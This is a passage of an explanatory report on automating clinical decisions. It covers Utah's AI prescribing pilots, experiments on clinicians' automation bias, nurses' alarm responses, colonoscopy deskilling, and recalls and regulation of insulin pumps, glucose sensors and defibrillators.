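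Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which Utah had meanwhile approved on 5 October. August AI renews long-term prescriptions, much as Doctronic does, and also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness assigns diagnoses from a questionnaire and drafts home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders. Both begin with human review, and HealthDay reports that both need written approval from regulators before reducing it.

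Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software starts treatment. A patient scans their face with an app and gives a medical history, and the software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400, a doctor reviews them weekly, after they go out. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. Choosing a new drug is a larger decision than renewing an old one, but a wrong choice here does less harm, since the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

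The case for automating renewals depends on what patients would otherwise wait for. Utah officials cite estimates that about 22% of the state's adults have no primary-care provider, and that poor adherence to medication is associated with some 125,000 deaths a year in the US. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, long enough to run out of a blood-pressure drug. But the first phase of the pilot already removes that wait, because a doctor reviews the request remotely, without an appointment. If someone applies a week before their pills run out, a review that takes a day doesn't interrupt their treatment, and catching even a small share of errors would justify the review on medical grounds.

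Removing the doctor mainly saves the doctor's time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told the Associated Press that he envisions physicians managing thousands more patients than they can today. That could matter a great deal in a state short of doctors, but this argument is about cost and staffing, and would hold even if the software answered no faster than a person.

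## Experiments on people who supervise automated devices

Most plans for automating clinical decisions keep a person in charge, as Utah's pilot did when doctors reviewed each renewal. That person makes decisions safer only by stopping the machine when it is wrong and not interfering when it is right. Researchers have tested both abilities, usually by giving clinicians a machine's advice and controlling how often it is wrong.

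Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Most of the recent experiments measure commission errors.

### When the machine is wrong

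Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

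Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably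 larger.

Other studies report much lower rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases in an experiment on pathology. In a crossover trial by the developers of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made errors by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 0.2% of observations. The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, whereas the mammography figures cover only cases in which the AI was wrong. A hospital needs both kinds of figure, the lower to estimate how often supervision fails overall and the higher to estimate how much protection it gives when the machine makes a mistake.

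Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that allowed for this. Thirteen family doctors interviewed simulated patients in 260 difficult consultations, and the AI ran in the background when the doctors couldn't see its advice. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the AI visible and 62% with it hidden. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its error 56% of the time if the advice was visible and 39% if it was hidden. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the advice, and it could also be due to chance (P = 0.09). One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

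The planted errors in these experiments are far more common than errors in a device good enough to use. The high error rate helps researchers measure the effect, but it may make participants more alert. A clinician who reviews 40 decisions a day from a machine that errs once in 1,000 decisions would encounter one error every 25 working days. That clinician could well be less vigilant than a participant in an experiment where a third or half of the advice is wrong.

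### Explanations, citations and warnings

Explanations may make clinicians less able to recognise bad advice, although developers often hope they will help. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested the effect of citations. They built CORA, a language model that retrieves medical texts and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if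 no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so these may have accompanied the most plausible errors. Still, the physicians checked the sources, as a careful reviewer should, and were misled by doing so.

A warning from outside the system may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings of the answer by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't show which part of the display helped, and the traffic light would fail on any error that all the models share.

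### Why the pair can do worse than the machine

A doctor and a machine together could in theory do better than either alone, because each can correct the other's mistakes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly selected half of the physicians to have access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who did not have it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved with AI help, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but *AI Consilium* notes that the combination again showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

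The decisions in the CORA study show where accuracy is lost. The lower two rows of this table are calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts.

| Who answers | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge of which one to believe | 692 | 94.0% |

In 48 decisions, only the physician was right at first, and physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them. In 171 decisions, only CORA was right, and physicians stayed with a wrong answer in 61. Compared with accepting every answer from CORA, their judgement saved 31 correct answers and lost 61, which accounts for most of the gap between physicians working with CORA and CORA alone. The physicians resisted bad advice at about the same rate as they accepted good advice, but they had far more opportunities to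 reject good advice.

That imbalance grows as machines improve. If a machine is right 99 times in 100 and a reviewer catches 65% of its errors, the reviewer improves overall accuracy only if they overrule fewer than about one in 150 of its correct decisions. The waiting inequality includes the same trade-off. Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who reliably stops the few fatal errors may be worth having even if the total number of mistakes goes up.

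Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. When the people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, perhaps because the people could tell when to rely on the AI.

Nearly all these experiments concern advice about a diagnosis, often in written cases. A nurse supervising an automated infusion has a different task, because the machine acts first and the nurse must notice when something is wrong. The evidence on alarms is closer to this task.

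### Waiting for someone to answer an alarm

Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units at a California hospital for 31 days. Audible alarms sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. The team examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2017) used video to measure how quickly nurses responded to monitor alarms on a general ward in a children's hospital. In 551 hours of recording, the monitors of 100 children produced 11,745 alarms, or about one every three minutes. Only 50 needed any action, about one every 11 hours. After adjustment for other factors, the typical response took 10.4 minutes. It took 1.2 minutes if the alarm signalled a lethal rhythm, and 3.5 minutes if the nurse had only one patient.

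Slow responses do not prove that the nurses were careless, because when 99.5% of alarms need no action, finishing another patient's care first is usually the right choice. The evidence is mixed on whether needless alarms wear nurses down, an effect commonly called alarm fatigue. An earlier study by Bonafide's group found that nurses responded more slowly after hearing many needless alarms, but the 2017 study found no such link. It did find that nurses responded more slowly as a shift went on.

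A device's requests for approval would compete with all these alarms for staff attention. If staff responded as quickly as they did on the children's ward, an ordinary request would add ten minutes to a decision. That delay is acceptable for many changes of treatment, but it is roughly the point at which a check on antibiotics for septic shock stops being worthwhile. Even the 1.2-minute response to a lethal rhythm would reduce a 50% chance of survival to about 46%, at the rate Stieglis and colleagues measured.

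The delay matters less if the device acts unless someone vetoes the action. If nobody answers the alarm, the patient gets the treatment the machine chose instead of none. But a veto prevents a wrong action only if someone responds before the machine acts. Designers therefore need to choose what happens when nobody answers, and the safer choice depends on whether a missed treatment or a needless one would do more harm.

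### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Supervisors also need to keep the skill they would use to correct the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The centres went on using AI, switching it on or off according to the date, so the study did not test what happens after AI is taken away, although news reports have often described it that way.

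In the three months before they began using AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations on days without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The researchers suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it.

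The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen too far for the AI to make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

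*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, and the AI had not helped them while they used it. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often with AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

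Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once a doctor stops using the AI. Their trial does not exclude a lasting loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Doctors who gained nothing from the AI may also have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Training with AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors.

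### Letting patients cancel a shock

The patient may be the person best placed to stop a needless shock. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an ICD should alert the patient through a phone or smartwatch before it treats. A patient who feels well could press a button to cancel the treatment. Otherwise, the device would pace or shock as usual. The proposal is hypothetical, and no trial has tested it.

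The ICD measures heart rate but can't directly observe whether enough blood is reaching the brain, which may differ between two patients with the same rate. The idea relies on the patient's response, because a patient who can read the alert and respond is getting enough blood for the moment. Whether there is time to ask depends on the heart rhythm.

| Rhythm the device reports | Patient's likely state | Time for an answer |
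|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Unconscious within about ten seconds | None |
| Very fast ventricular tachycardia | May faint within seconds | Little or none |
| Slower ventricular tachycardia | Often awake, sometimes dizzy | Often minutes |
| Atrial fibrillation with a fast pulse | Usually awake | Minutes or longer |
| Electrical noise from a broken lead | Awake, with a normal heartbeat | As long as necessary |

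In fibrillation, the alert can't help, because the patient will be unconscious before they can act on it, but it need not do harm if it runs while the device is detecting the rhythm and charging. In slower tachycardias, the patient could use the wait to stop the car or climb down from a ladder. The wait also gives the rhythm time to stop by itself, as about 35% of these tachycardias do, according to evidence that Noordman and colleagues cite.

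A stable rhythm can deteriorate, so one press should not cancel treatment permanently. The proposal would repeat the alert every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine and every five minutes for the following hour. That makes 27 alerts in 70 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a frightened person. A watch that estimates blood pressure could replace most of them. The proposal also includes a timeout that would let the device override the patient above a set heart rate. This would protect someone whose tachycardia is about to cause a collapse, but a device with a broken lead often registers electrical noise as an extremely fast rhythm. After the timeout, it could then shock a patient who is awake and whose heart is beating normally.

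Patients with some wearable defibrillators can hold off a shock by pressing two buttons at once, which an unconscious person can't do. ICD patients would have less reason to practise responding to a similar alert on a phone. With modern programming, only about 7% of them have an inappropriate shock in four years, so many would first face the alert years after learning what to do. The phone could also be in another room, a bystander could press the button, and a criminal might hack the app. A trial would need to compare the alert with slower detection settings, which don't require the patient to do anything.

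### What a supervisor can add

People can use information that the machine does not have. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose measurements are identical at one moment, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model that uses only that moment's data gives both the same prediction. A better model could include the trend, but it would still lack other information, such as a daughter's report that her father is confused or a surgeon's plan to operate in an hour.

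People can also recognise faults that the device was not designed to detect. The investigators in the Control-IQ trial found the software error without approving individual doses. Supervising many patients together avoids the delay of checking every action and can reveal a pattern that would look like bad luck in one patient.

Consent is a separate reason to involve people, and a more accurate algorithm would not remove the need for it. A dying patient may want a doctor to turn off an ICD's shocks even when the device is working perfectly. Before an emergency, someone has to explain that choice, what the device will do by itself, and how the patient can stop it.

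A supervisor needs enough time to reach a judgement before the action does harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but participants who followed wrong advice moved closer to it under time pressure. If the danger develops in seconds, the supervisor has to set limits beforehand.

The supervisor also needs information from somewhere other than the machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias increases when an output is hard to verify. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable change in doctors' notes or decisions when a chatbot's assessment was available in real consultations, where the doctors could question the patient themselves. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary, as in Utah, has no independent source of information, and neither does a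 nurse whose only oxygen reading comes from the sensor that controls the device.

Practice matters because supervisors should rarely see a serious error. Hospitals could have staff regularly do the task by hand, or insert test cases with known errors among the real ones, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans. The test cases would also measure how many errors supervisors catch, which a hospital can't learn from how often supervisors agree with the machine.

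Finally, the supervisor must be able to stop the device easily, and the device must do something safe when stopped. Abruptly ending an infusion that supports blood pressure could harm the patient more than the fault that prompted the stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. A system that lets the supervisor accept a dose with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it would encourage the same behaviour.

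Fear of blame can also weaken a supervisor's authority. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the US and found that healthcare AI sold as autonomous operates under near-total human oversight, partly because of liability. They describe a "double bind" in US malpractice law, under which doctors can be held responsible for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Naming a doctor as supervisor without providing the time or information to intervene gives the hospital someone to blame but does not make the patient safer.

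## What injury reports, registries and recalls show

Some faults appear only once a device is in ordinary use. Far more people rely on it than any trial enrols, parts wear out or come from a bad batch, and the user may be asleep when an alarm sounds. Manufacturers, hospitals and patients send regulators adverse-event reports, each describing a single injury or malfunction. If a product proves faulty, the manufacturer recalls it, which can mean taking it back, updating its software or changing the instructions. Registries record what happens to patients with a certain device or condition at participating hospitals.

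These records include failures at every step of an automated treatment. A sensor can misread, the software can miscalculate, a safety check can signal a fault that does not exist, or the drug can leak away before it reaches the body. A machine that works as designed can also do harm because of where people use it.

### False readings

In November 2025 Abbott began recalling some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they could read lower than the true level. By 7 January 2026, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The harm FDA describes comes through users' own decisions. People who believe their glucose is low may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin, which raises a level that was already high.

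An automated pump connected to such a sensor could make the same mistake by itself. If the true glucose is 180 mg/dL and the sensor reads 65, the controller stops basal insulin when the patient needs more of it. FDA's count does not separate people with automated pumps from those who chose their own doses. Abbott advises users to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms, but a controller can't detect symptoms or take a meter reading.

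A sensor that reads too high is also dangerous, because the controller then gives insulin that the patient doesn't need. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of some Libre 3 sensors for this fault, with two reported injuries, according to ACP (2024).

Abbott (2025) traced the false low readings to one of several production lines. A trial of any size would have missed the problem if its sensors came from another line.

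A fractured lead can cause false readings in an ICD. The broken ends of the conductor rub together and produce electrical noise that the device misclassifies as a fast heart rhythm. The noise continues after a needless shock, so the device may shock the patient again.

The best-known case is the Sprint Fidelis, a thin lead that Medtronic stopped selling in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. Medtronic said in 2009 that the lead's failures might have contributed to 13 deaths, four of them during attempts to remove a lead. A faulty implant can therefore put patients at risk whether they keep it or have it removed.

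Medtronic also wrote software to recognise the noise. Heart muscle needs time to recover between beats, so repeated intervals of about 130 ms (460 beats a minute) very probably come from a damaged lead. If the ICD detects enough such evidence, it sounds an alert and requires a longer run of short intervals before it treats. The patient may then have time to reach a clinic, although some leads fail too quickly for the alert to help.

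Pulse oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples at the University of Michigan. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The researchers used recorded race and did not measure skin colour, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of pigment.

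All of those readings would fall within the 90–96% target that the SAVE-O2 AI trial set for its automatic oxygen device, so a controller with that target would not give more oxygen. A nurse with the same reading could make the same mistake, but might notice that the patient was breathless or confused. Subtracting a fixed amount for darker skin would not solve the problem, because the error varies between people and from one reading to the next.

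### Mistakes in the dose calculation

A controller can also go wrong when its sensor is accurate. When a pump loses contact with its glucose sensor, the software has to estimate what happened during the gap. ItsRecalled, a website that republishes recall entries, describes a defect in one version of the software for Tandem pumps with Control-IQ+, the successor to Control-IQ. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the software calculated the trend incorrectly and could give too much or too little insulin. Eight binary digits can hold numbers only up to 255, so the defect may have come from how the software stored the reading.

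FDA's record of what appears to be the same recall covers only 85 units. Its instructions are to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and keep using the pump, which then delivers insulin at the rates in the user's personal profile without automatically adjusting them. This fallback is useful because the patient still gets basal insulin.

In August 2025, Tandem started a recall over a separate defect involving pumps paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, the defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and so cause hypoglycaemia.

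### When stopping is the dangerous response

In November 2026 FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that could falsely detect a blockage. When this happened, the pump sounded an alarm and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's announcement. FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

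The patient in the earlier five-minute example shows how a false alarm could lead to an injury. She needs one unit of basal insulin an hour, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. Suppose the pump stops at midnight, when her glucose is 120 mg/dL, and she sleeps through the alarm until seven. If the insulin already in her body wears off evenly over four hours, she misses the effect of two units by four o'clock and three more by seven. In this simple model her glucose rises by 250, to 370 mg/dL, and she may be developing ketoacidosis.

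Stopping makes more sense when the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't reaching the patient anyway, and a pump that kept pushing could build up a dose that enters the body all at once when the blockage clears. That dose would be small at first. If this patient's pump kept trying to deliver her basal insulin for an hour while it sounded the alarm, at most one unit would build up, which would lower her glucose by 50. For basal insulin, a limited period of further attempts would probably do less harm than stopping until someone wakes up. A mealtime dose would be larger, so a designer might treat it differently.

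The right fallback depends on the fault and on what happens if the machine has misdiagnosed it. An insulin pump should usually stop when glucose is falling towards a dangerous level. A pacemaker that can't distinguish heartbeats from noise keeps pacing at a fixed rate, because a patient with no heartbeat of their own can't wait for a repair.

Tandem's earlier recalls involved parts that play no role in delivering insulin. The Mobi has a motor that vibrates to alert the user, and its software monitors the current through that motor. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice says that the software could wrongly detect a motor failure, and the pump then stopped delivering insulin. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by early November 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

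The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice explains that faulty speaker wiring could stop Tandem's t:slim X2 pump. HCAM's *FDA Alert* lists 59 reported injuries and no deaths. The fault also prevented audible alerts, according to Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), so a sleeping patient could stop receiving insulin without hearing an alarm.

Stopping insulin because a pump can't raise an alarm causes one of the emergencies the alarm is meant to warn about, though a designer could reasonably argue that such a pump should not run unattended. The vibration fault was worse in this respect because the motor worked, and the pump stopped only because the software wrongly diagnosed a failure.

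Software can stop treatment even when it plays no part in dosing. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes a 2024 recall involving Tandem's iPhone app for the t:slim X2 pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until it shut down. Testing the dosing algorithm in simulated patients would not have exposed the fault, because those tests don't include the phone or the battery.

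### Insulin that never reaches the patient

The Omnipod 5 is a disposable pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin and adjusts insulin automatically. Its manufacturer, Insulet, began two recalls in 2026 because pods could leak.

In the March recall, the tubing inside some Omnipod 5 pods could have a small tear that let insulin leak into the pod. The leak did not always set off an alarm. By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice. FDA warned that using more than one affected pod in a row increased the risk, so changing the pod, the usual remedy for unexplained high glucose, might not help.

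In the May recall, the tear was just above the skin in the cannula, the thin tube that enters the body. Users might notice wetness or the smell of insulin, or nothing at all. The recall also covered two older Omnipod systems that do not adjust insulin automatically. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice reports 24 serious injuries and no deaths as of 20 May.

A leak can cause an automated controller to give too little insulin, because the pump records how much it has pushed out, not how much the body has absorbed. In the five-minute example, the controller counted 1.5 units of insulin on board and predicted that glucose would settle at 160 mg/dL. If half of that insulin had leaked, glucose would settle at about 198 mg/dL. The controller would withhold insulin because it had counted insulin that the patient never received.

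Later glucose readings would be higher than forecast, so the controller would give more insulin. That could make up for a small leak but not for a large one, which would let most of the extra insulin escape too. The Omnipod 5 can issue an alert when glucose doesn't respond as expected, but FDA told users of affected pods not to rely only on alerts.

### AEDs on hospital wards

Hospitals put AEDs on general wards so that the first nurse to reach a patient in cardiac arrest could deliver a shock without waiting for a resuscitation team. Paul Chan and colleagues (2010) used a national US registry to see whether this helped. They analysed 11,695 cardiac arrests at 204 hospitals that had introduced AEDs, and staff had used one in 39% of the arrests. The table gives survival to hospital discharge, and the last column compares the groups after adjusting for differences between patients.

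| First rhythm | Arrests | Survived, AED used | Survived, no AED | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shockable | 9,616 | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) |
| Shockable | 2,079 | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| All | 11,695 | 16.3% | 19.3% | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) |

Most of the patients had a rhythm that a shock can't treat, so the AED could not help them even if it classified every rhythm correctly. It could still do harm, because staff had to stop chest compressions while it analysed the rhythm. With a manual defibrillator, trained staff can often read the rhythm during a shorter pause. Attaching the AED and following its prompts may also have distracted staff from compressions or finding the cause of the arrest.

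The registry did not record how long compressions stopped, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Staff also chose when to use an AED, and may have used it more often for patients who were already less likely to survive. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared patients within the same hospital units, so differences between units are unlikely to explain it, although differences between patients in the same unit could.

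If the AEDs caused the difference, they led to about 33 additional deaths in every 1,000 arrests, all among the 822 patients with non-shockable rhythms. To offset these deaths, the devices would have had to raise survival among the 178 patients with shockable rhythms from about 40% to 58%. Survival in that group did not detectably improve, perhaps because hospital staff could already deliver a shock quickly by hand.

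This result is compatible with the Public Access Defibrillation trial, in which sites with AEDs had about twice as many survivors. Without an AED, a shopping centre usually has no defibrillator until an ambulance arrives, and shockable rhythms are more common there than on a hospital ward.

### How often ICDs shock needlessly in practice

Registries are particularly informative about ICDs because the device stores a recording of the rhythm that led to each shock. Experts can examine the recording and decide whether the shock was appropriate. An insulin pump also keeps a record, but that record can't show whether a high glucose reading came from a leak, a meal the user forgot to enter or an infection.

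Johannes van Rees and colleagues (2011) followed 1,544 people who had received an ICD at a hospital in Leiden since 1996. In the first year, 7% had an inappropriate shock, and 18% had one within five years. Newer devices and slower settings, which the randomised trials support, have lowered the rate. In the PainFree SST study, Angelo Auricchio and colleagues (2015) followed about 2,800 people whose ICDs had improved detection software. Within a year, 1.5% of those with an atrial lead and 2.5% of those without one had an inappropriate shock. The study enrolled patients prospectively to test one manufacturer's devices, so its results may be better than an average clinic's.

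Subcutaneous ICDs have a lead under the skin instead of inside the heart. This avoids some of the problems of leads in blood vessels, but the device has to detect heartbeats from further away. It may count the electrical recovery after a beat as a second beat and read a pulse of 100 as 200. Lucas Boersma and colleagues (2017) reported that 8.1% of patients in the EFFORTLESS registry had an inappropriate shock within a year. Michael Gold and colleagues (2021) found a rate of 3.1% in UNTOUCHED, a later study with newer devices that were set to treat at higher heart rates.

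In SCD-PROTECT, a wearable defibrillator gave inappropriate shocks to about 0.5% of patients, a rate that looks low partly because they wore it for only about two months. If the risk stayed constant, the rate would be about 3% a year.

These rates correspond to very few errors per heartbeat. A heart at 60 beats a minute beats about 31.5 million times a year, so if 2% of patients have an inappropriate shock each year, there is one such patient for every 1.6 billion beats monitored. The annual figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to have an ICD, because patients feel the shocks but don't notice the correct decisions.

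### From a count of injuries to a rate

Judging how dangerous the Mobi pump was from the 1,248 injuries in its recall would require knowing how many people used an affected pump and for how long. That many injuries would mean a risk of about 12% among 10,000 users, but about 1.2% among 100,000. The FDA warns against using its database of adverse-event reports to calculate rates or compare devices.

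Manufacturers sometimes publish enough data to estimate an injury rate. Insulet said that its May recall covered about 7 million pods, of which about 60%, or 4.2 million, had been used or had expired. The 24 reported injuries amount to one for every 175,000 of those used or expired pods. Most of the pods may have had no tear, so the risk from a torn pod was probably much higher.

Counts also depend on who reports. Abbott first announced 736 severe adverse events worldwide, only 57 of them in the US, although the recall covered about 3 million US sensors. More of the faulty sensors may have gone to other countries, or doctors and patients there may have reported problems more readily. Regulators never hear about many injuries. A US government audit in 1986, before the law required hospitals to report device problems, found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of them to FDA.

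An early count of serious cases can be far too low, and publicity can raise it without any change in the device. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* reports that Insulet knew of 18 serious cases when it began its March recall. HealthExec's *FDA announces recall on insulin pump pods* gives 29, and by 17 April the figure was 476. By then Insulet had added more batches to the recall, and people who heard about it may have reported earlier injuries that they had blamed on something else.

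It is also hard to establish that a device caused an injury. People with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis because of an infection, a missed dose or a bent cannula. If each of the 4.2 million pods in the May recall had lasted its full three days, they would have provided about 34,500 years of treatment. If two in every 100 users have ketoacidosis in a year for any reason, about 690 cases would occur during this treatment, so several of the 24 reported injuries could be unrelated to a leak. A hundred cases caused by leaks could also go unnoticed among the rest.

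Injury reports help identify how a device failed. A few reports of pumps stopping after the same alarm can be enough to find a software defect, even if nobody can calculate how often it occurs. The defect may never appear in a trial because it is too rare or because the manufacturer introduced it in a later update.

The reports cannot show whether patients would be safer without automation. People who inject insulin forget doses, inject twice or misjudge a meal, and these errors do not lead to recalls. Randomised trials have shown that automated delivery keeps glucose in range for longer. To compare the dangers, researchers would have to count ketoacidosis and severe hypoglycaemia in the same way among similar people with and without automated delivery, including those whose device had failed.

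## How regulators approve and monitor devices that act continuously

Regulators ask for evidence before a device goes on sale and collect reports of injuries afterwards. Approval is harder for a device that acts continuously, because nobody can review its decisions one at a time. The reviewer has to judge its sensor, rules, limits and response to faults in advance. The United States and the European Union do this differently. Even within the US, two kinds of automated device that a patient's life may depend on go through different reviews.

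### Risk classes in the United States

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as accurate labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

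A new type of device starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk, according to FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). It can leave class III if FDA agrees, through a procedure called 510(k), that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale that does not need premarket approval. If no such device exists, the manufacturer can ask FDA to create a new class I or II category through a De Novo request. Later manufacturers can then use 510(k) by comparing their devices with the first one.

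Implantable defibrillators (ICDs) are in class III and need premarket approval, the strictest route to market. Manufacturers make most later changes through supplements to the original approval. Benjamin Rome and colleagues (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for implanted heart-rhythm devices between 1979 and 2012. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, which later fractured in many patients, reached the market through a supplement without a trial in patients. Premarket approval therefore does not guarantee that the current version of a device has been tested in people.

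### Why AEDs moved to full approval

For years, manufacturers sold automated external defibrillators (AEDs) through the 510(k) route even though the devices were in class III. The law allowed this for device types that predated May 1976 until FDA called for full premarket approval applications. FDA did so for AEDs in January 2015, in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015).

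The FDA accepted that many AEDs worked, but its main concern was how manufacturers designed and built them. Since its advisers met in January 2011, manufacturers had carried out more than 40 further recalls in the two more serious categories, affecting over two million AEDs. Common causes included poor design control and inadequate checks on purchased parts.

The two routes differ most on these points:

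| | Premarket approval (ICDs and AEDs) | 510(k) with special controls (insulin controllers) |
|---|---|---|
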